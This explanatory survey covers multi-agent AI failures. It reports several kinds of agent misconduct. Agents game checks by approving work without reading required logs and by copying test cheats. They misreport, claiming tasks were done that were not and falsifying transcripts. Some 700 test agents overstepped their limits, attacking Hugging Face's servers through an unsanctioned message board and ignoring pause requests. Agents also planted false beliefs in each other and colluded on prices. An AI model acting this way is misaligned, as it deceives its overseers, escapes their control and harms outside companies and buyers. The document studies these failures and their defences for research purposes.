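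Testing an agent's competence would not reveal this kind of attack, because the altered models scored almost exactly the same as before on a general knowledge test. The false facts also outlasted the conversation. When agents later looked up stored chat histories to answer questions, they still gave the false answer in 27% to 51% of cases on the first set of facts.

In *Colosseum* (2026), several dishonest agents kept making the same false claim about another agent, such as that it was away all week. Belief in the claim typically rose in proportion to the number of agents making it. The group's success at scheduling meetings suffered less, so checking only the results could miss the false belief.

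### Who can write to whom

The contagion model assumes that all agents are equally likely to meet, but agents in a real team are connected in a particular pattern, or topology. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made one of six GPT-4o-mini agents an attacker and varied the connections between them. All the agents answered the same questions and revised their answers over ten turns, much like a debate with one dishonest participant. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents in the first and tenth turns.

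| Topology | True or false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| All connected | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

On factual questions, a single attacker lowered the star's score by 28 percentage points and the chain's by 9. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable. Their results only partly support this, because the fully connected group lost less on factual questions than every arrangement except the chain, and had the best final score in maths. Dependence on a hub is a more likely problem. The outer agents in a star receive messages only from the centre, while each honest agent in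 a fully connected group can check the attacker's claim against the answers of four other honest agents.

Maths answers barely got worse in any arrangement. The agents could check them by reworking the problem, which isn't possible for a fact they don't know.

The safest topology also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found the star riskiest for Qwen3-VL and a mesh riskiest for Llama 70B, while GPT-5.4 scored at most 3% on the paper's measure of risk under any topology.

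Cutting connections also blocks corrections, which travel along the same links as errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff mathematically. Agents need enough connections to pool their evidence reliably, but few enough to keep errors from spreading widely. In some cases a middle range of connections satisfies both conditions, and in others no network does.

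### Agents with email and a shared chat

All of these results come from simulations. But in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in a live laboratory setting for two weeks in February 2026. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, lasting memory, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers talked to them, often trying to make them fail.

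The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a stranger's secret, but did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

The agents could also edit the files that held their operating instructions. A message that led an agent to change one of those files could therefore affect its behaviour long after the conversation ended.

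Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Humans prompted most of the agents' actions. The set-up also departed from the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which is not meant for use by several people at once. The study is good evidence that agents with these powers can pass on harmful behaviour outside a simulation, but it provides little evidence about whether a message would keep spreading without human prompting.

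### Finding and isolating the source

A defender who can see all the messages can look for agents that behave strangely compared with their neighbours. *G-Safeguard* (2025) does this by treating the system as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. A graph neural network, a model that learns from both the points and the links, flags suspicious agents. *G-Safeguard* then changes the connections between agents to contain the attack.

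*G-Safeguard*, which changes the connections between agents, recovered over 40% of performance in tests with prompt injection. It covered attacks through instructions, tools and memory on chain, tree, star and random networks, and its detector also worked on larger systems without retraining. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later defence that also changes the connections, lowered toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o while keeping the success rate above 90%.

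In the contagion model, isolation works by removing carriers. With b = 0.5 and g = 0.1, a detector would need to remove another 40% of carriers each round to stop the spread.

But detectors also flag honest agents. If a detector wrongly isolated 2% of the remaining honest agents each round and never reconnected them, a healthy system of 50 agents would lose about 9 in ten rounds. The damage is worse when the isolated agent is a hub. *BlindGuard* (2025), a similar defence meant for unfamiliar attacks, once flagged the harmless central agent of a star-shaped network and cut its outgoing links, so it could no longer pass anything on to the others.

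Detection also depends on bad messages looking unusual. BlindGuard was good at containing attacks that shifted the meaning of messages in a uniform way. A false claim that is argued calmly and well, like those in Ju and colleagues' experiment, may not stand out.

Isolating an agent also does not remove what other agents have already saved from it. In that experiment, the saved chat histories kept causing false answers after the altered agent was gone, so a defender would still have to find and correct every stored copy, including those that other agents had reworded.

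## When cooperating agents break rules together

Agents can also fail their principal when no outsider has interfered and every message between them is true. Suppose the firm buying laptops tells its warranty and ordering agents to check each other's work, and forbids them to approve anything without reading the other's full records. Reading takes time, the work is nearly always right, and the firm scores the pair on how often their verdicts are correct. Both agents may start approving work they haven't read, so the firm loses the check it was relying on even though the laptops still arrive.

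This is collusion, as when sellers' agents keep prices up or debaters avoid challenging each other in front of a judge. But those agents are supposed to compete, while the purchasing agents were told to cooperate, so an observer cannot treat their cooperation itself as a warning sign.

Working as a team can make agents more likely to break rules. If the agents share a score, one that insists on following a rule lowers its partner's score as well as its own. Agents that gain from a shortcut tend to repeat it, and a partner that sees the gain may copy them. When agents share what they find, the whole group can use a shortcut that only one of them discovered.

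### A rule that costs points

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game much like the firm's arrangement. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and explains how it works. Two agents play ten rounds. In each round, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accepts or rejects the other's answer. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log.

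The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only about 1,000 characters per round. No log is ever sent in full, so an agent that follows the rule rejects every time. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the work, whether or not anyone saw a log. After each round, both agents see the result and write private notes, which they keep for later rounds.

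If the partner's answer is right with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, Qwen3.6-27B, solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. Over ten rounds with two verdicts each, a pair that always accepts would average 174 points, compared with 26 for a pair that follows the rule.

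A penalty for approving bad work does not easily fix this. Luo and colleagues consider a scheme in which a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong approval costs 1 + λ. Approving unseen work still pays better as long as

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

Following the rule is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong approval exceeds about 12 points when p is 87%, or 197 points when p is 99%. The temptation to break the rule therefore grows as the agents get better at their jobs.

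Shi and colleagues tested ten models. In 93.6% of runs, both agents accepted each other's work without the log in at least one round. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, they did so in 66% of all rounds, and in 79% of cases it became the norm. Luo and colleagues scored ten of the 50 task sequences separately for each model:

| Model | Rounds in which both agents accepted without the log | Tasks solved |
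|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

Each figure in the middle column comes from only 100 rounds, so small differences mean little. But Gemma solved about as many tasks as models that broke the rule five or six times as often, so differences in skill can't explain the gap. The violations also did some harm. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, 10.5% of its verdicts approved incorrect work.

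### Deals, copying and coincidence

The agents arrived at the same shortcut in different ways. Rzeczpospolita reports that those running Gemini 3.7 Flash made an open deal in 90% of cases, telling each other that the log would not fit and that both should accept. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common pattern (62.5%) was that one agent risked an approval and collected the points, and the other then followed. In 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided to ignore the rule without discussing it.

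A monitor that reads messages could catch the deal, and it might infer the copying from the order of events. If two agents arrive at the shortcut separately, there would be no messages about it to read. *Colosseum* recommends that auditors look for collusive actions, not just talk of collusion, which also avoids accusing agents that discuss a deal but never carry it out. Agents might also hide an agreement in ordinary-looking messages, which would make even an explicit deal hard to spot.

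The agents' private notes show how the separate route works. An agent follows the rule and rejects work that comes without the log. The feedback marks this verdict as wrong because the partner's work was right, and the agent then writes that it should not insist on the log. All 100 of the Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted work without the log. When one of these agents had been rejecting, it accepted in the next round 97.2% of the time after such a note and never after other notes. Qwen3.6-27B agents did so 63.8% of the time after a loosening note and 11.4% of the time after other notes.

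The partner may hardly matter to this process. Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary Qwen3.6 agent with one they had trained to keep the rule. The ordinary agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also ordinary. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Each agent seems to have learned mainly from its own feedback.

It is debatable whether that counts as collusion, since the agents barely influenced each other, but the firm would lose its check either way. Giving each agent a new partner would probably not help. Deleting the agents' memories ended the rule-breaking, according to Rzeczpospolita, but agents on long jobs need them.

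### What one accepted cheat does

Copying plays a much larger part when agents can see each other's finished work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, using programming problems. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each problem had one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code that targeted the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

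Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

Part of that gap exists because the team read in its instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read the same statement, 30 cheated. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer comparison. The cheating rate was already 44% with none in the record, and one accepted cheat raised it to 96%.

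With no labels in the record, agents copied a cheat about as often when its author recommended it in the team chat (53 of 84) as when the author stayed silent (54 of 84). Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission, but also that the record gives agents a working method they can use even after a reviewer has rejected it.

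Cheating also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after a single planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks worked on a second problem, so the spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the problem.

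Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result is not enough to rank companies, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Whether an impossible rule invites violation

One might object that these experiments give agents rules that make their work impossible. People also ignore such rules, and we don't usually conclude that they are conspiring.

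The agents could have kept the rules, but then they could not have scored well. In the game with the logs, they could have rejected every time, and in Vaid's experiments, they could have stopped and reported the fault.

A version of the game in which the log fits into the messages allows a more direct test. Qwen3.6-27B still accepted without the complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts. That figure overstates the violations, because Luo and colleagues required a verbatim copy and counted a reformatted log as missing. When they compared only letters and digits, the rate fell to 35.0%, and some of those acceptances may have followed a nearly complete log. The corresponding rate when no log could fit was 72.5%. Violations are therefore much more common when the rule is impossible to follow, but impossibility does not account for all of them.

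The objection has more force as an account of why the agents broke the rule. Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding agents simply for accepting. If the agents only wanted points, they should have accepted more often. Instead, Rzeczpospolita reports, joint rule-breaking with Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. (The table's 85% for that model covers only ten task sequences, so the two figures need not match.)

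According to the newspaper, the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving the higher purpose of judging the work correctly. The original reward gave them that justification, but points for accepting did not. This result covers only one model, but it is evidence that the agents were not purely seeking points. At least some of the violations may have occurred because the principal rewarded something other than what it required.

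Luo and colleagues removed that mismatch in training by scoring verdicts according to the evidence behind them. An agent lost a point for accepting without a log, received no penalty for rejecting without one, and earned a point for a correct verdict based on a log. They also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks, and agents trained without this reward solved fewer tasks.

Joint rule-breaking by Qwen3.6-27B fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of rounds on new task sequences after the model was trained on 192 shorter games. The model solved 86.5% of tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. The feedback during the game had not changed and still marked most rejections as wrong. The improvement held with a reworded rule and with different message limits, but all the tests used the same kind of game, so it may not carry over to other rules.

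### Seven hundred agents and a test they could not pass

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of them began leaving each other messages.

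The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry over six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

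The attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI delayed major training runs as a result.

METR concluded that the agents attacked another company more to learn how the test's scorer worked than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the information they were after could not have improved their scores.

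Impossible tasks also contributed to this incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This helps explain why agents looked for help, but an agent with an impossible task could have reported that and stopped.

The incident combined all the routes to joint rule-breaking. Agents set up message boards independently. The founder of the main board did not know that another board had appeared about five hours earlier. Many agents then followed others' example. They also made explicit arrangements, including assignments, vetoes and requests to hold off. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

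Much of this was good teamwork by ordinary standards. Agents specialised, shared files and helped others with similar tasks. Some agents with little budget left, or no hope of passing, ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others information. Other agents recruited them and pressed them to do it.

METR judges that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

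### Who joined and who refused

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

An agent could need little persuasion to join another in breaking rules. In an example from OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI believes the unsanctioned communication grew out of training some of its models to work in teams.

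OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may have welcomed a justification for something they were inclined to do anyway, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten agents would join such an attack.

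About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. Anderson expects correlated failures like this whenever many copies of a model face the same situation, and recommends running monitors on a different model, ideally from a different family.

OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

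The inquiry also had limits. OpenAI set its scope, and METR's team had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, although it found their judgement was often poor. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones.

Anderson concludes more broadly that safe agents can form an unsafe group. Vaid's results support this, since a model that seldom cheated alone cheated in nearly every case once it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Anderson also expects rogue groups to drift towards more ambitious goals, because an agent with a large goal needs helpers more. The incident offers little support for this, as the group stayed fixed on its test scores.

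Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that read the board, called the activity unethical and left. One agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another rejected the idea. Some agents also took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson's analysis, published the same day as these details, found no evidence of agents trying to report or stop the group, but OpenAI's examples show that a few tried to stop parts of the activity.

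### When agents report cheating

In a Google DeepMind experiment, some agents in a group working on mathematics also objected to cheating. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, describes how they reported a cheat to the rest of the group. Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop the cheat from spreading.

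Agents in both groups could post objections. This helps a group doing mathematics, because members can point out false results, but most members of the Hugging Face board had come to find a way to pass off a false result. Their conventions for holds and vetoes helped them coordinate that work. Agents that disapproved could leave, which made the remaining group more willing to do it.

Vaid's experiments suggest that the timing of a report matters as much as the number of agents making it. In an unlabeled record, one warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In a separate test with one cheater among six teammates, only 2 of 80 agents cheated after two warnings.

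The same kind of warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After reading the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

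## How competing agents reach high prices and crowd shared resources

Sellers' agents can also act together at someone else's expense, even though each could win more orders by undercutting the others. In the laptop purchase, the incentive to undercut keeps the price from settling at $900, but only while each seller decides independently.

### Measuring collusion

Economists compare prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more profit in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximize total profit. If sellers offer identical laptops that cost them all the same amount, the competitive price equals that cost. If the laptops differ a little, the competitive price is somewhat higher because some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer.

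The collusion index places the sellers' actual profit between the profits at these two prices:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Each seller earns a profit of 0.0815 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If the sellers averaged a profit of 0.14, the index would be about 0.49, meaning that their profit was about 49% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

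A low index can also result from very high prices, because sellers that charge far more than the monopoly price lose many customers and earn little. Readers therefore need to see the price alongside the index.

### When a high price can last

In a single round, every seller has a reason to undercut the monopoly price. If one seller in Lee's market cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each of the others' profits falls to 0.08. But if the sellers compete over many rounds, the others can respond to the cut.

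Suppose each seller earns 50 a round while all keep the price high. A seller that undercuts the others earns 90 for one round, after which the others drop to the competitive price for good and everyone earns 20 a round. The discount factor δ is the present value of one unit of profit earned in the next round. It is lower if the seller is impatient or the market may not last.

Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, or 50/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 90 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the high price holds when

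50 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 20δ,

which means that δ ≥ (90 − 50)/(90 − 20), or about 0.57.

When δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 500 and undercutting only 270, but when δ = 0.5, undercutting is worth more, at 110 to 100. Lee's market has a similar threshold. The most profitable undercut in that market is to a price of about 1.60, which earns 0.355, so the monopoly price can last if δ is at least 0.56.

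A high price is harder to maintain with more sellers. If n sellers of identical laptops share the orders equally, one that slightly undercuts the others multiplies its profit by n but earns nothing once the punishment begins. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

The calculation doesn't show how sellers would first arrive at a high price, or whether agents built on language models weigh their options this way.

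### Two sellers running GPT-4

Lee's design builds on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told how demand depended on price or that their rival was an AI.

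Economists had already seen competing programs reach high prices using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Those programs are impractical for most firms because they need a long and costly training period, which a language model does not need.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first set repeated this priority and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The second added that pricing below the competitor will typically increase sales.

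Prices exceeded the competitive level of 1.47 under both sets of instructions. With the first set, they sometimes passed the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second set, the average price was 1.69, and the reported profits give an index of about 0.55. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first set whether lower prices sell more, the agents said yes 20 times out of 20, so the hint about selling more seems to have worked by drawing attention to undercutting rather than by telling them something new.

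The agents may have kept prices up to avoid price wars. Of more than 88,000 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences changed prices. They reset the game to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. It fell by 0.038 when they inserted sentences about undercutting instead.

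Erasing the notes can't explain both results, so the sentences did affect prices. But the effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

The finding also held with a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the index works out to about 0.43. That is lower than GPT-4's near-monopoly profits but still well above the competitive level.

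### Punishment may not be what holds the price

The discount-factor calculation relies on harsh punishment, for which the evidence is weaker than for high prices. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, when one agent lowered its price by 1, the other's next price was about 0.10 lower with the first set of instructions and 0.02 lower with the second. These responses are in the direction expected of punishment, but far milder than a permanent return to the competitive price.

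Fish and colleagues also told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This should act like a lower δ and make undercutting more attractive, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patience can matter, because two patient agents kept prices high, but that differences between the agents weakened collusion.

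*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) calculates how much Q-learning programs could earn by deviating from high prices in the best possible way. Undercutting for a single round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which is usually taken as evidence that punishment works. But the best deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they never tried this more profitable strategy.

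Lee's results hint at something similar in language models. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 18% of the time. Agents running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 22% of the time. A seller could usually have undercut the going price by a few cents without prompting a price cut in the next round.

Whether the Q-learning programs are colluding depends on the definition. Huang and colleagues define tacit collusion as requiring both high joint profits and responses that make every deviation unprofitable. The Q-learning programs would fail the second condition. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, under which learning programs collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. The broader definition fits the interests of the firm buying laptops better,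 because it pays the same $900 whether or not the sellers punish deviations. A regulator who tests only for punishment could miss the problem.

### Sellers that run the same model

Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models. The models were the cheapest from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and the agents couldn't communicate. The table shows the last 50 rounds. The competitive price in these markets would be 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

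| The four sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Markets near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 of 20 |
| All GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 0.92 | 19 of 20 |
| One of each model | 1.41 | 0.02 | 3 of 20 |

GPT-5 nano has the lowest index and the highest prices. Its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they drove customers away, which left buyers worse off than a successful cartel would have.

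Agents running the same model can start at the same price without agreeing to. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. The price then usually fell for a while and levelled off. In four of the all-Gemini markets it never fell, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit while describing the situation as stable cooperation. Some apparent collusion may therefore be identical agents making the same choice and not changing it.

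Inviting sellers that use different models may not help a buyer avoid this. The fully mixed market, with one of each model, had an index close to zero, but the market that combined Claude and Gemini had the highest index of all. The fully mixed market's result is also uncertain, because its difference from the average single-model market is no longer statistically significant once Lee corrects for making seven such comparisons.

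### Sellers that can talk

In pricing experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could talk on a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

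Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could no longer agree on prices by message, but they still coordinated, matching each other's prices to the penny through the public board where they listed their goods.

Sellers with identical costs would also match prices if they competed down to cost, so price matching alone doesn't prove collusion. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but doesn't report the price level, an index or the number of runs, which makes it hard to tell how much buyers lost.

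Huang and colleagues tested three sellers with a cost of 10 over ten rounds. The lowest price won each sale, and the sellers could broadcast non-binding messages. They counted a run as collusive if prices trended upwards or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. One run out of five was collusive with basic instructions, none with added advice to value long-term returns, and three with that advice plus a patient, reward-seeking persona.

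Five runs per set of instructions are too few to support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the persona made collusion more likely. Three of the ten runs under the last two sets of instructions were collusive, and chance alone would put all three under the same set one time in six. A count of zero also doesn't show that collusion is rare, because if it occurred 45% of the time, there would still be none in five runs about one time in twenty. The sellers could also talk to each other, so the result may have involved an agreement, although Huang and colleagues call it tacit collusion. The test shows that this kind of collusion can happen, but gives almost no information about how often.

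### When every agent reaches for the same resource

Agents that think alike can also harm themselves. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although the agents could communicate, they were so similar that they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

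The same thing can happen with anything scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, because their models and histories will differ. It also suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, though it says this depends on their instructions and willingness to cooperate.

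Incentives can cause overcrowding even among agents that think differently. Huang and colleagues gave five agents a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to more than 20, each agent received

its request × (20 / total requests)².

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If the others all ask for 8, an agent that asks for 4 gets only 1.2, compared with 2 if it also asks for 8. Asking for 8 is therefore the best choice in any single round, whatever the others do, but if all five do it, each gets 2.

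Huang and colleagues told one group of agents to put their own results first, a second to put staying within the limit first, and a third to aim for both. The second and third groups wasted less than the first, but all three overloaded the server. Some agents kept refusing to lower their requests even though every agent saw a report of the losses after each round. A cap of 4 units per agent would have solved the problem without relying on agents to restrain themselves.

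A few agents can also capture a scarce resource by helping each other. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, agents A, B and C each had a ten-hour job in two stages, but only 20 hours of cheap computing were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, sometimes describing C as an ally, and C often did the same for A. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to finish their jobs and B did not. When it cost $80, the alliance broke down after A finished, and C completed only its first stage.

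The harm here is less clear than it seems. With 20 cheap hours and jobs that take ten, at least one agent had to miss out. If the agents had taken turns, each would have completed its six-hour first stage, leaving two cheap hours, and none could have afforded the second stage at the higher price. The alliance was unfair to B, but it got two jobs done instead of none. Six trials of one puzzle can't show how readily agents form such alliances in other games.

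### Do simulated markets exaggerate the risk?

Real sellers' agents may well collude less easily than simulated ones. Most of the simulated markets have two to four sellers, who see every price immediately and never face a new entrant. Real sellers have different costs, and a large buyer can bargain with them or leave. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market omits many real complexities. Many models don't collude even in the simulations. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), most of the open-source models priced below the competitive level, and Llama-3.1 8B often sold below cost.

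The number of sellers (n) probably matters, since the threshold of 1 − 1/n rises with n. Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, but it's unclear whether group size affected how well they colluded.

The complaint about suggestive instructions is weaker, because firms want profit and will write instructions accordingly. Wording does have a large effect. When Fish and colleagues ran auctions between two bidders, those told that lower bids bring higher profits each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for those told that higher bids win more often. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automated process revised agents' instructions purely to increase profit. Agents with the revised instructions colluded more stably than agents with the original ones, and continued to do so in markets with different demand.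 A firm could arrive at such instructions without mentioning collusion, by keeping whichever version earned the most.

Instructions that favour competition only partly curb collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, competitive wording reduced the most collusive episodes with GPT-5 but left its usual prices largely unchanged. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that telling agents not to collude weakened collusion, but notes that firms may have no incentive to add this instruction and regulators may be unable to verify it. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a similar ban in markets where sellers chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's account, the ban did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

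Evidence from real markets is thinner. *Institutional AI* cites research showing that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon Marketplace, and Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu as users of generative AI for pricing. Neither fact shows collusion. The best field evidence still comes from German petrol stations, which used simpler software. Lee notes that in towns with two competing stations, margins rose when both had adopted the software but not when only one had. We would expect this pattern if the programs were responding to each other. It makes the laboratory results harder to dismiss, but it does not show how large the effect would be with language models.

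### Finding it and proving it

Experimenters can calculate the collusion index because they chose the costs and demand. A regulator doesn't know either precisely, and high prices can also come from high costs or strong demand.

Reading what agents write may not do much to reveal collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitoring agents' reasoning cannot detect it. Lee searched the agents' notes for strategic terms such as "collude" and found them in 34% of DeepSeek's notes, 23% of Gemini's and 21% of Claude's. Judged by these terms, DeepSeek would have seemed the most collusive, although its markets were far closer to competitive than Claude's or Gemini's. A shopkeeper cannot find out by asking the agent either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into collusion with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

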